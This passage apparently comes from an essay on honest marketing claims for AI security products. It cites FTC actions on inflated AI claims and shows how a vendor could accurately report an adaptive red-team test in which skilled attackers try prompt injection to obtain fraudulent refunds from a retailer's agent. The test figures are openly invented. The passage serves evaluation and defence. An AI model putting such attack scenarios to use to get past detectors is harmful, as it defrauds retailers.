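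The FTC continued to pursue exaggerated AI claims in 2026, though the following two cases did not concern detectors. In March it settled with Air AI, which had marketed "conversational AI" as able to replace human customer service staff, according to CFO Dive. In August, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over a service that supposedly used AI to listen to consumers (FTC, 2026). The Omnilert lawsuit does concern a detector, but it is a private negligence claim.

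### Wording an accurate claim

A vendor of the refund detector might advertise:

> Our detector stops 99% of prompt-injection attacks.

This could be an honest report of a fixed test and still mislead a retailer whose attackers adapt. A better version, with invented details, would be:

> In October 2026 an outside laboratory, which we paid in advance, gave 30 skilled attackers up to 100 tries each to get a fraudulent refund. They could read the agent's replies but not the detector's scores. Version 3.2 of the detector, with its threshold at 0.7, stopped 12 of the 30 attackers. At the same threshold, it flagged 30 of 3,000 harmless customer emails.

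The longer claim specifies the attackers, their budget, the threshold, the date and the tester, so a retailer can compare the test with its own situation. It also includes the counts needed to calculate a confidence interval.

Vendors may object that nobody will read a four-sentence claim and that a competitor who advertises 99% will win the sale. An advertisement could shorten the claim to "stopped 12 of 30 skilled attackers given 100 tries each" and link to the rest. Large buyers can help with the second problem by requiring every bidder to report results from the same adaptive test.

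The retailer should be equally careful about what it tells its customers. "AI protects your account from 99% of fraud" would repeat the vendor's mistake. "Our refund agent cannot pay more than $500 without a person's approval" is easier to check, and if the software enforces the limit, it stays true even when the detector fails. If the vendor changes the detector or the retailer changes the agent, both companies should keep the date and version number on the old test result and not present it as a result for the new system.
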